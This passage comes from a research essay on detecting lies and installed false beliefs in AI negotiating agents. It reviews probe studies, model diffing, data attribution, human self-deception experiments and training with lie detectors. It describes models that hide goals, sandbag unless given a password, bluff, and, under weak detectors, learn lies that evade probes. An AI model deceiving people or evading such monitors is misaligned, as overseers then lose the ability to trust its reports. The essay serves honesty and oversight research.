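Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, also found that simply asking the model was hard to improve on. In five settings, they quoted each Claude model's statements back to it and asked whether they contained falsehoods, which gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Training the model beforehand to admit to deception in unrelated conversations raised this to 0.88 at best, and the probes they tried did worse than simple prompting.

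In three of these settings, the researchers had trained the model to conceal something or give wrong answers, yet it often recognised its own false statements when they asked about them separately. It had learned to lie in one situation without learning to defend the lie everywhere. An inspector who can question a second copy of a negotiator may therefore learn things that the first copy denies.

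But this sort of questioning can also produce false confessions. Wang and colleagues tested a model that solved maths problems properly only when given a password. They had it continue its conversations by writing the user's next message. In these messages, the user objected to 77% of the model's wrong solutions, but also to 40% of its correct ones.

### Lies that may be errors

All of these scores depend on the labels. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their examples with full information about how each was produced, about a quarter of the labels changed. They offer three explanations for why their detectors failed on new kinds of lies, and under each explanation, some of the "lies" may not have been lies.

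A model may not know why it did something. Researchers showed a model examples in which the correct answer always had a star next to it, then put the star next to a wrong answer. The model chose the wrong answer and gave a plausible justification that didn't mention the star. If the part of its processing that wrote the explanation had no access to the real cause, the model was sincerely wrong about itself, and training on the label "lie" could not teach it to report that cause.

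Some of the lies may also have been reflexes. Smith and colleagues give the example of a stick insect, whose body makes predators think it is a twig. The insect doesn't plan to fool anyone and can't stop doing it. Similarly, a model that is unsure of an answer may switch to the user's opinion because of how the question is worded, without aiming to mislead the user.

The remaining explanation is that the context changed what the model believed. In one scenario, a model plays a drug company's media representative and tells a customer that a packaging fault caused a recall, when the company was worried about contamination. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the model may hold different beliefs while in the role. If so, a detector that correctly judged the statement sincere would be marked wrong, while one that had only learned to notice a change of context would score well.

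This possibility is a particular problem because comparing a model's answers in two contexts is a standard way to label lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) still uses it for some of its test data. A negotiator that tells its company 40% and the defendant 60% would count as a liar by this method, even if its belief changed when the defendant made an offer.

### Role-play

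Researchers often get models to lie by putting them in a story, since their ordinary assistant persona has been reluctant to deceive. Smith and colleagues doubt that this always produces real lies. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a Secret Service agent who assures the president that some documents are safe, despite a breach. Gemini wrote the scene like fiction, describing the agent's posture and racing heart. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Gemini may not have been trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who says something false on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience.

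To find out whether models took such scenarios seriously, Smith and colleagues asked them whether they would be likely to receive these instructions in real use. Larger and newer models mostly found the scenarios unconvincing. When the researchers asked Gemini what job whoever wrote the instructions probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher. The questions may have prompted suspicions that Gemini wouldn't otherwise have had, but its guesses make it hard to treat its answers in the scenarios as attempts to mislead.

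Sometimes a model may just be trying to follow instructions. In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question, announced a plan to misuse the answer, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan. This admission suggests that it wasn't trying to fool the user.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models, some from the ordinary assistant and some from 15 personas that reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the ordinary assistant's beliefs, even if the persona would agree with it. This standard suits an overseer who worries about users reading falsehoods, whatever the cause, but it would mislead the defendant. If a negotiator's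 persona believes the 60% and decides which offers to refuse, a defendant who treats the 60% as a lie will offer 26 and end up in court.

Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed even by their definition, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same persona's instructions. The researchers suspected that the probes had learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth. To check, they asked a model for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then gave the probes a correct answer in the wrong brackets and a wrong answer in the right ones. Probes that had learned to associate dishonesty with disobedience rated the correct answer as dishonest and the wrong one as honest. If a company told its negotiating agent to bluff by saying 60%, such a probe might easily miss the bluff because the agent was following instructions.

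Every earlier probe failed at least one of three tests like this. A simple new probe passed all three after the researchers trained it on elementary facts that included answers that conflicted with the instructions. The earlier failures therefore seem to have come from the training data at least as much as from probing itself.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by counting a statement as a lie only when the model's written reasoning shows that it is lying, as Cooney and colleagues did. But Smith and colleagues warn that this labels every lie that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning as honest. A detector that responded only to written plans to lie would then look like a general lie detector.

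### A more accurate probe

The most recent results are also the most encouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in which the text itself shows whether a statement is a knowing falsehood, and used it to train larger probes that read several layers and many words at once. They tested these probes on lies that nobody could identify from the text. In this test, two models deny having a hidden goal that only one of them has, and the transcripts contain no reasoning that would reveal which one is lying. The best probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.96.

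Hollinsworth and colleagues also say that their probes are highly effective in the hidden-goal setting of Cooney and colleagues, where earlier probes failed. If that holds up, the near-chance scores from a few months earlier reflect the limits of simple probes trained on narrow data, and activations may contain much more information about trained lies than those scores suggested. If half of all claims were bluffs, about 94% of the agents cleared by a probe this accurate would be sincere, so a defendant using it could pay them 45.

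The researchers inferred the two models' beliefs from how the models had been trained, so the circularity remains. The probe was trained on other kinds of falsehoods, so it is less likely to have been just telling the two models apart. It could still have detected something other than a known falsehood, such as one model's familiarity with the goal.

The honest model's denial was also true, and an instrument that can tell a lie from a true statement might not tell a lie from a sincere error. A more direct test would use three negotiators that all say 60% when the evidence supports 40%. Researchers could train one on documents that implant a belief in 60%, teach another to represent 40% and bluff, and give the third only a habit of saying 60%. A good instrument would flag the bluffer and show that the first agent will refuse 40%. The probe that Slocum and colleagues used on implanted facts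 might well clear the first agent, but it also cleared prompted beliefs that gave way under pressure.

### Which bluffs inspection exposes now

Inspection is good at exposing a capable model's lie about a plain fact when the model's instructions led it to lie and the inspector can read its reasoning. A developer can often read its own negotiator's reasoning. It can also question a second copy in private, look up how it trained the model, and build a probe for those particular weights. The claimant's company could probably find out whether its agent privately put its chance at 40%, provided the agent hadn't learned to keep the estimate out of its reasoning. Cooney and colleagues didn't train their model organisms to evade the detectors, so their results don't show how well detection works on models trained to do so.

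The defendant is in a much weaker position. The claim of 60% contradicts an estimate inside the claimant's agent, but nothing the defendant can see in the conversation. Even if the claimant's company handed over the activations, the defendant would need a suitable probe. Cooney and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, and their cut-offs still didn't carry over well to trained lies. The claim is also a matter of degree, while nearly all the lies in these studies contradict something that is simply true or false. A detector has less to find when a bluffer claims 60% and its estimate is 55% than when it denies a fact.

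At present, rivals can hardly use inspection to expose bluffs unless the other side cooperates. Overseers can do this much better, though they have the most trouble with lies that training produced and the model doesn't write down. If inspection is already pushing any agents towards sincere error, the pressure more likely comes from developers that penalise the lies they catch than from opponents that give more to agents they find sincere.

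## Reading how a belief was formed and reading what it is now

A company that trains its negotiator to believe in a 60% chance leaves traces, such as training documents, earlier versions of the model and emails about the plan. Inspecting the model's current state doesn't uncover these records, and probes often fail to distinguish implanted facts from real knowledge. Inspecting how the belief was formed might show where it came from. Whether that would make the belief unprofitable depends on what the other side uses it for.

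Other people can use a belief as evidence about the world and to predict what the believer will do. If a colleague is convinced that it will rain, that is some evidence about the weather and a reason to expect the colleague to carry an umbrella. If the colleague turns out to have read last week's forecast by mistake, the belief is no longer evidence about the weather, but it is still a reason to expect the umbrella.

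In the patent dispute, the defendant already knows that the evidence supports 40%. It uses the claimant's belief only to forecast which offers the claimant will refuse. Learning that the company had implanted the 60% belief would not change that forecast, so the defendant would still pay 45.

### When the origin matters

The origin matters more when the belief also serves as evidence. Take an invented contest in which agent A is either strong or weak, and agent B gives each a probability of 0.5. Strong agents are confident 90% of the time and weak ones 20% of the time. If B reads that A is confident, the probability that A is strong rises to:

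0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

If A's developer installed the confidence without regard to A's strength, the confidence carries no information about that strength, and the probability stays at 0.5. Either way, A acts on its confidence and will fight if B does.

Conceding is worth 0 to B, and fighting a strong A is worth −4. The table gives the average value of fighting in two cases, one where fighting a weak A is worth +6 to B and one where it is worth −1.

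| What B can read | Probability that A is strong | Fighting, if a weak A is worth +6 | Fighting, if a weak A is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is confident | 0.82 | −2.18 | −3.45 |
| A is confident because its developer installed the confidence | 0.5 | +1 | −2.5 |

In the +6 case, B concedes if it sees only the confidence and fights once it knows the origin. In the −1 case, it concedes either way. So reading the origin removes the advantage of an installed belief only if B would rather fight a weak opponent than concede. The patent dispute resembles the −1 case, because a trial against a claimant with a 40% chance costs the defendant 55, while a settlement costs 45. If the claimant's real chance were 20%, a trial would cost only 35, and a defendant that discovered this would no longer settle.

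B has some protection even if it can't inspect how A's belief was formed. In the +6 case, B should fight whenever the probability that A is strong is below 0.6. If developers install confidence in more than about 55% of all agents, the probability that a confident agent is strong falls below 0.6, and B should fight every confident agent it meets. This hurts agents that are confident because they are strong, so they have a reason to disclose their histories, much as claimants with strong cases have a reason to disclose their files.

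### What an agent should conclude from its own history

An agent that learns where its belief came from may also have to revise it. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) gives the example of someone convinced that fleas sing who then discovers that an experimenter adjusted people's brains to give them odd beliefs. It would seem irrational for that person to keep the belief.

Hanson's subject is priors, the probabilities that people start from before they see any evidence. Standard models take everyone's priors as known to everyone, which leaves no room for wondering how people came by them. Hanson therefore adds an imaginary earlier stage, at which nobody yet knows which priors they will get. At this stage, person i has a pre-prior, q_i, which covers both the facts and the process that hands out priors. His "pre-rationality" condition is that for any event E:

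q_i(E given that the priors are p_1, …, p_N) = p_i(E)

In words, your prior should be what you would have reached by starting from your pre-prior and learning which priors everyone received.

The condition has strong consequences, though it looks mild. Hanson imagines two astronomers with the same data, one of whom thinks the universe is finite and the other infinite. If they disagree because their priors differ, each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only when a smaller universe really was more likely. He must also believe that the other's prior correlates with the truth only to the extent that it correlates with his own. Neither can think that, whatever the size of the universe, nature was equally likely to have swapped their priors.

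This is hard to reconcile with ordinary accounts of where priors come from. If a gene makes some people optimistic, a brother and sister have the same chance of inheriting it, and neither is more likely to inherit it when optimism is warranted. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson says people who disagree in this way must each believe "my prior had special origins". The easiest way to avoid that belief is to have the same prior as everyone else.

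Suppose the claimant's agent learns that its company trained it to believe 60% and would have done so however weak the case was. The training is then no evidence about the case, so a pre-rational agent would go back to 40%. To keep the 60%, it would have to think that the company would have installed that figure only for a case that deserved it. To maintain an installed belief, the company therefore has to keep the agent ignorant of the belief's origin or give it a second false belief about that origin. A defendant with access to the training records could try showing them to the agent.

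Current models may not respond as Hanson's condition requires. Slocum and colleagues' document-trained models held their beliefs almost as strongly after a warning about their training. Hanson's argument also covers only differences in priors, since he treats differences in information separately. It isn't obvious whether an implanted belief is a difference in priors or in information, because a forged report of a courtroom victory reaches the model in the same way as the genuine text it learned everything else from.

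The argument is disputed. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* finds the paper unusually interesting for its length but "not clearly right". One objection is that every chain of justification has to start somewhere, so people who find a bias in the process that produced their prior don't automatically have to give up that prior. This seems a fair answer to the general worry that all minds have imperfect origins, but it is less convincing for an agent that has seen the email in which its company chose the number 60.

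### Reading the whole history

In an online discussion of bargaining between advanced AI systems, one participant asked whether honesty would still be a problem if everyone could read everyone else's mind after a short delay. Another replied that an agent that can't lie might still build a successor with different goals, or modify itself for strategic reasons, so it would need incentives not to do either.

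The first participant imagined something more thorough, with agents reading each other's entire histories, including those of their predecessors. The participant's example was a French and a Russian system, each clever enough to deduce almost everything about how the other was created. Both still ran on human hardware in human institutions, and constant leaks exposed their logs through every round of modification. The other participant expected existing bargaining theory to be enough to make negotiations go well if agents could see each other's histories and were trying to bargain well.

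Including predecessors is essential. When a company deploys an agent that believes 60%, the company, not the agent, has made the strategic decision, perhaps in a meeting. Reading the agent's thoughts only from the day it started work would miss that decision.

However, even a complete history of how the belief was formed wouldn't change which offers the claimant's agent refuses. To make the belief unprofitable, the defendant would have to refuse to pay for it.

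### Refusing to reward a strategic belief

Suppose the defendant has a policy of treating any claimant with a strategically installed belief as though it knew the truth. The defendant offers 26, the claimant refuses, and the trial costs the defendant 55 instead of 45. The belief is already fixed by then, so the defendant loses 10 and gains nothing from that claimant. The defendant must therefore be able to commit to the policy, for example through a rule that others can verify. It must also make the policy known before the claimant's company trains its agent, while the company can still be deterred from installing such a belief.

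Each company that decides against installing the belief and sends an accurate agent saves the defendant 19, because the company settles for 26 instead of 45. The policy is worth having if it deters more than 10/29 (slightly over a third) of the companies that would otherwise install the belief.

The policy costs less in the quantity game, where it means producing 1/3 whatever the rival believes, as Heller and Winter's rigid firm does. The firm loses 1/144 in profit against each deluded rival and gains 7/144 for each rival it deters, so the policy is profitable if it deters more than one in eight. Formation inspection would let the firm apply the policy only to rivals with installed delusions and still accommodate those that are honestly mistaken.

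A refusal doesn't have to be certain. Another online discussion was about programs that play Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One participant suggested that a program facing an opponent committed to driving straight should also drive straight just often enough that the opponent would have done better by cooperating.

In the patent dispute, how often the defendant should refuse to pay depends on what accurate claimants receive. A deluded claimant receives 45 if the defendant pays and an average of 25 if the case goes to court. If accurate claimants receive 26, the defendant must refuse more than 95% of the time to make the delusion unprofitable. If accurate claimants with weak cases receive 40, as they could under DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure, refusing slightly more than 25% of the time is enough. Each deluded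 claimant that still appears then costs the defendant, on average, only about 2.5 more than settling would. A threat against strategic beliefs therefore costs much less to maintain if honest agents also get a decent deal.

The same discussion raised the serious objection that the opponent might respond with another policy, such as punishing anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from its own. If the defendant refuses to pay for installed beliefs and the claimant's company refuses to deal with anyone who asks where a belief came from, they end up in court. Which side gives way depends on what each expects the other to do, and reading a belief's history doesn't remove that problem.

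Mistakes about a belief's origin are also expensive. Suppose the claimant has a strong case and knows it, but the defendant wrongly concludes that the claimant's confidence was installed and offers 26. The case goes to trial and costs the defendant 75 instead of 45. That loss of 30 is three times what the defendant loses by refusing a weak claimant whose confidence really was installed.

### Histories without a strategic step

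Some distorted beliefs would pass even a thorough reading of the agent's history. For instance, the partisan newspaper readers that Heller and Winter mention may reason faultlessly about everything they read.

Suppose courts have ruled on ten similar patents and the patent holder won four times. The claimant's agent reads five of the rulings, three of them wins, and estimates a 60% chance of winning. Every document is genuine and the inference is reasonable. Someone checking a log of what the agent read would find nothing wrong, because the error comes from the five rulings it didn't read, four of which the patent holder lost.

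It may also be unclear whether the agent stopped at five because it ran out of time or because it tends to stop when the evidence looks good. An inspector with enough access could rerun the research several times with the rulings in a different order. If the agent usually stopped while the victories were ahead and kept reading while they were behind, its stopping habit would bias its estimate, even if neither the agent nor its company had planned this.

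Beliefs that spread by copying create a harder problem. Suppose 100 companies train negotiators as honestly as they can, and ten of the negotiators end up overconfident by accident. The next year, the other companies copy those ten because they got the best settlements. Soon nearly all the agents believe 60%, but each one's history contains either an innocent error or a sensible decision to copy a good performer.

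None of these agents would violate a policy against strategic origins. The distortion would show up only across the population, where companies copied overestimates but not equally large underestimates. Hanson's argument still applies. He notes that if children get their priors by copying visible adults, there is little reason to think that some children are better at picking accurate priors. Likewise, an agent that learned its estimate came from whichever negotiator earned the most would have reason to doubt it, since those earnings came from opponents' concessions, not from accurate forecasts.

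The defendant could refuse to pay extra for any mistaken belief, whatever its origin, which would remove the advantage that makes the error spread. But it would then have to know which beliefs were mistaken, and it would go to court against honest agents that had misread the case law. Reading a belief's history is most useful when the defendant doesn't know the truth, but that is also when the history is least informative.

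### Comparing a model with its earlier versions

Researchers have made progress in reading what recent training did to a model. The usual approach, model diffing, compares the model with an earlier version of itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed both versions 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations over the first five tokens. They translated this difference into words. When they added a magnified copy of the difference to the newer model's activations while it generated text, its answers resembled the documents it had trained on.

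They tested 33 models with narrow extra training, including 20 with implanted false facts. They gave these readings to a GPT-5 agent, which could also put five questions to each pair of models. The agent identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models, while an agent without the readings did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on nothing but sequences of numbers, and the agent with the readings found this without asking any questions. It did worse on specific details, earning one of the top two grades for only 30% of the models.

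The traces faded when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false fact reduced them considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agents generally couldn't identify even the subject. Some models also absorbed the false facts less well as the share of ordinary text rose. But Slocum and colleagues' main recipe for implanting beliefs already used equal numbers of synthetic documents and web pages, so a company that followed it would unintentionally hide much of the evidence. Broad training of the kind that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left almost no readable trace.

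A newer method, described in *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), compares the scores that the two versions give to every possible next token and counts which tokens' scores the extra training raised most often. It beat the earlier method at every dilution tested, up to two ordinary documents for each one about the false fact. It requires only the models' output scores, which a company might be more willing to share than its weights.

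Researchers tried the method on a model with 52 implanted false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs, but words related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate", still appeared near the top of the list. The results depended on the input text. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

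Lists like these need a lot of interpretation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried to get fuller descriptions by using two networks trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Given the difference between two versions of a model, the describing network named the secret word that the newer version was hiding for most of their test models. The most informative readings came from text before the user's message, so the newer model didn't have to answer anything. The method was worse than the best alternatives at detecting a model that had become broadly misaligned, but better than questioning alone.

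The most relevant failure involves a belief that a model acts on but doesn't state. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes two comparison methods that found undocumented differences between a preview and a stable release of Google's Gemini. Neither method detected that a version of Gemma had learned to assume its users were female. Both found only side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. A negotiator's estimate of its chances could be just as easy to miss if it shows only in the offers the negotiator accepts.

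Asking a model is sometimes enough to uncover an implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues found that models often revealed an implanted fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. They attributed this to the synthetic documents, which tended to present the fact as surprising. A developer who wanted to keep the belief hidden could write the documents differently.

### Tracing a belief to its documents

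Comparing versions can reveal that something changed, but not which documents changed it. Training-data attribution tries to find them. A common tool is the influence function, which estimates how a model's answer would change if its developers had left out one training example and trained it again. For a training example z and an answer a, the score is:

∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇L describes how that error changes as the weights change. H describes the curvature of the training error, and researchers have to approximate it because it is far too large to compute in full. Roughly, an example scores highly if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

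Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether high-scoring training sentences mention both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France for the fact that Paris is in France. For each fact, they removed the sentences that mentioned both entities, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a second model without them. For facts that only the first model had learned, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both entities, and only 26% in models trained on Wikipedia. With one of the methods, about two-thirds of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one entity.

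Some of this may not be due to the instrument. Removing the supporting sentences reduced the models' accuracy on these facts by less than four percentage points, so models seem to learn some facts from scattered, indirect sources. The models were also small and old-fashioned. Even so, any inspector who wanted to judge a belief by its source would have trouble if no source could be identified.

Implanted beliefs should be easier to trace, because a developer has to supply documents that support them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts and tried to find the documents that taught them. One standard method recovered about 90% of these documents when a single document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 did. Irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced its success to almost nothing.

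They traced part of the problem to how the methods measure error. If the model gives a word probability p, the usual measure and an alternative based on log-odds are related by:

∇L(usual) = (1 − p) × ∇L(log-odds)

The usual gradient vanishes as p approaches 1, so the better a model has learned a fact, the less the words that taught it contribute to the score. Using the alternative measure and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document improved recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, and in one setting raised it from 1% to 100%.

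These tests used at most 50 documents per fact, whereas models typically needed thousands to believe the facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted. But an inspector wouldn't need to find them all, because a few forged reports of courtroom victories would be enough to start a search for others like them.

An overseer with the training data could attempt this now. A rival would first need the data, or at least an earlier version of the model, and would have to trust that what the claimant's company handed over was real. Even then, the trace might only show that the company had trained its negotiator on patent rulings, which it could have done for innocent reasons. To show that the belief was strategic, the rival would need evidence that the documents were false or one-sided and that the company had chosen them for that reason. It would probably have a better chance of finding that evidence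 in the company's emails than in its model.

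## What selection under lie detection has produced in people and in models

No one has yet made AI agents compete under inspection, selected the most successful and tested whether they believed their own claims. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on people who were about to persuade someone, and from language models trained with rewards that depended partly on a lie detector.

### Trivers's hypothesis

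From the 1970s onwards, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that people who believe a falsehood avoid the cues that can reveal a knowing liar's intention to deceive. They add that self-deception spares people the mental effort of lying and can reduce retribution if the truth comes out.

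A patent lawyer who says a case has a 60% chance but privately puts it at 40% has to hide their doubt and remember not to contradict the claim later, while a lawyer who believes the 60% doesn't. The argument that inspection favors sincere false belief is the same, except that the doubt would show up in a probe's reading instead of a hesitant voice. The point about retribution matches the effect of fining caught bluffers in the quantity game.

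The difficulty is that people detect lies only slightly better than chance, as Bond and DePaulo concluded in a 2006 review. If hardly anyone notices a lie, the liar has little to gain by believing it. Schwardmann and van der Weele reply in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019) that laboratory studies may understate how well people detect lies in ordinary life, where the liar may have to convince a spouse, a recruiter or a loan officer.

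Even weak detection might be enough, because human evolution had many generations to accumulate the tiny gains from slight distortions that others rarely notice. That argument doesn't apply well to a company choosing among a few AI negotiators.

### Confidence before a paid attempt to persuade

Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the hypothesis on 688 people in two experiments. In the main experiment, 288 people took a ten-minute intelligence test. The researchers then told half of them, the contestants, that they could earn €15 by persuading other participants, who played employers, that they had done well. Before the contestants met the employers, all 288 people privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group of four. Reporting what they really thought gave them the best chance of winning a €3 prize.

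Half of the people in groups of four are in the top two, so an accurate average would be 50%. The contestants averaged 62.0% and the others 57.8%. The 4.2-point difference was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers left out one person in the comparison group who had answered 5%. But a follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%. These answers are unlikely to be bluffs, because the employers never saw them and exaggerating would have lowered the chance of winning the prize.

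To find out whether confidence helps, the researchers varied it at random. A computer showed each contestant a coloured ball, which was black three-quarters of the time for people in the top two and a quarter of the time for everyone else. A black ball was therefore good news, but some people got misleading news by luck. Each contestant then sat down with four employers in turn and, in one sentence, stated a percentage chance of having been in the top two.

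Each extra percentage point of a contestant's private confidence raised an employer's estimate by about 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57), partly through the number the contestant stated and partly through the contestant's manner. At the same rate, the extra confidence of people who expected to persuade someone would raise an employer's estimate by only one or two points.

One part of this experiment comes unusually close to testing whether better inspection favours sincere error. In a third of the sessions, the employers took a three-minute tutorial on signs of lying, such as fidgeting and fast breathing. Schwardmann and van der Weele expected these employers to respond more to contestants' private confidence, because they should have been better at seeing through exaggeration, but they didn't seem to respond to it at all. Other things being equal, they did rate contestants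 who had really done well about 14 points higher than those who hadn't, whereas untrained employers could hardly tell the two groups apart.

Taken at face value, this means inspection rewarded ability and not confidence. But very few contestants in those sessions got misleading news, so the researchers couldn't properly separate the two, and they say the result is difficult to interpret. If self-deception is a defence against detection, people should deceive themselves more when they expect to face a better detector. This experiment couldn't show whether they do, because the contestants didn't know about the tutorial.

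Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to have to persuade others, and that the extra confidence made them more persuasive. When participants could gather information about their performance, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news. The claimant's agent would do much the same if it stopped reading patent rulings while victories outnumbered defeats.

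### Debaters who argue a side chosen at random

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested whether experienced persuaders keep their opinions separate from their job, using 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. The organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting the EU's introduction of free movement, and randomly assigned each team to argue for or against it. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before they spoke, they answered questions in private, with prizes for accuracy.

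Some questions concerned facts that would help one side if true, such as whether more than 35% of British survey respondents saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area for their country. On average, debaters arguing for the motion gave the facts that helped their side a probability about 7 points higher than their opponents did. The two sides also differed by about 6 points in how likely they thought the motion's supporters were to win most of the other debates on it. The effect on how they split a donation between two charities was too small to distinguish from zero.

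An hour of debate did little to reduce these differences. The gap over facts narrowed to about 5 points, and the gap over who would win widened to about 8. The debaters could list more of the other side's arguments afterwards than before, so they hadn't simply ignored it. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced and successful debaters showed less bias about the facts, but no less about which side would win.

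These results fit Trivers's hypothesis poorly in one respect. The bias appeared even though everyone at a debating competition knows that the sides are random, so a debater who privately disagrees with a speech has no lie to conceal. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the bias to preparation, because debaters put more work into arguments for their own side and don't fully allow for this when they form an opinion. An AI negotiator told to prepare the strongest case for its client might develop the same bias, even if no one could read its internals and no one cared whether it was sincere.

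Debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side also received higher scores. Belief may make people more persuasive, but a debater who already knew good arguments for one side might both believe it and argue it well. The earlier experiment is better evidence that confidence itself helps, because it used randomly chosen balls.

Schwardmann and colleagues compare their results with earlier laboratory work, which found effects nearly five times as large on average. The smallest effect in their comparison, 0.11 of a standard deviation, comes from Soldà and colleagues, whose 600 participants had to persuade others in writing. The effect was 0.31 of a standard deviation when Schwardmann and van der Weele's participants expected to meet people face to face. A person's face and voice reveal more than text does, so Trivers's hypothesis would predict a larger effect face to face. However, the two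 studies also differed in their participants and tasks.

In an experiment that Babcock and colleagues published in 1995, 94 people bargained in pairs over a fictitious lawsuit similar to the patent dispute. Pairs who learned their sides before reading the case materials disagreed more about what the judge would award than pairs who learned them afterwards, by about 0.93 of a standard deviation. A replication found effects about half as large.

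Biases as large as the debaters' would make a modest difference to the two companies. If the claimant's agent's estimate drifted from 40% to 46%, it would refuse offers below 31 instead of below 25. If the defendant's agent also drifted a few points in its own favour, they could still settle, because the legal fees leave a range of 30 between the least an accurate claimant would accept and the most an accurate defendant would pay. Self-persuasion on this scale would not raise an agent's estimate to 60%.

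These experiments all show a tendency that people already have, but not what produced it. The tendency might have evolved to get past lie detection, as von Hippel and Trivers argue, or it might be a by-product of how people search for arguments. eggsyntax questions whether human habits are a good guide to AI. That doubt applies to both explanations, but less strongly to the second, because a language model can also be given one-sided tasks.

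### Training models with a lie detector

Researchers can apply this pressure to models experimentally. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a developer that can't afford to check every answer carefully. Its cheap reviewers prefer a lie to the truth unless they are alerted to the lie. The developer pays for careful checks on a small sample, trains a lie detector on it, and gives the detector to the cheap reviewers. A careful reviewer then checks any answer the detector flags.

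The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each containing some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a fault has caused an entertainment app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the fault, and the deceptive one denies that anything happened. An answer counted as deceptive if it directly contradicted the background facts.

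The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta. Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5% of the examples, using activations from the middle of the network, and then simulated the reviewers' choices on the rest. A lie that the detector missed had a reward of 2, the truth 1, and a lie that it caught −1. The probability that a reviewer preferred the truth to a given lie was:

exp(reward for truth) / (exp(reward for truth) + exp(reward for lie))

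With these rewards, reviewers would choose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time and, by the same formula, a detected lie about 12% of the time. The paper gives the second figure as 5%, which would correspond to a reward of about −2 for a detected lie.

The outcome depended heavily on how the model learned. In one method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the scores that another model, trained on the reviewers' choices, gives them. In the other, DPO, it learns from the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset and never tries out its own. These are three of the resulting models:

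| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from its own answers (GRPO) | 57% | 93% |
| Learning from its own answers (GRPO) | 95% | 8% |
| Learning from fixed pairs (DPO) | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped when the detector caught less than roughly 70% of lies. The trained model then lied in answer to most questions, and some runs ended with more than 85% deceptive answers. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. If negotiators respond the same way, one that practises on live opponents and learns which of its claims succeed will be riskier to train with a detector than one that learns from an archive of past negotiations.

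The 70% figure is surprisingly high. Suppose that a model lied without regard to what the detector would catch. If the detector caught a share d of its lies, their average reward would be:

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

Indiscriminate lying earns more than the reward of 1 for the truth only if the detection rate d is below a third. At 70%, it would earn −0.1. The GRPO models must therefore have learned to favour lies that the detector missed. A detection rate measured before training can badly overstate how well the detector protects afterwards. The 53% threshold for catching bluffs in the quantity game has the same weakness.

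Developers might end up on the wrong side of the threshold just by trying to avoid false alarms. When Cundy and Gleave set the detector to wrongly flag about 1% of truthful answers, it caught about 91% of lies, but that fell to about 68% when they allowed only 0.1%.

A penalty for straying from the starting model also made a difference. GRPO scores an answer as follows:

score = reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

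The starting model had already learned from the answers that reviewers preferred, and Llama's developer had trained the underlying model for honesty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as β increased, but when β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that escaped detection. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less.

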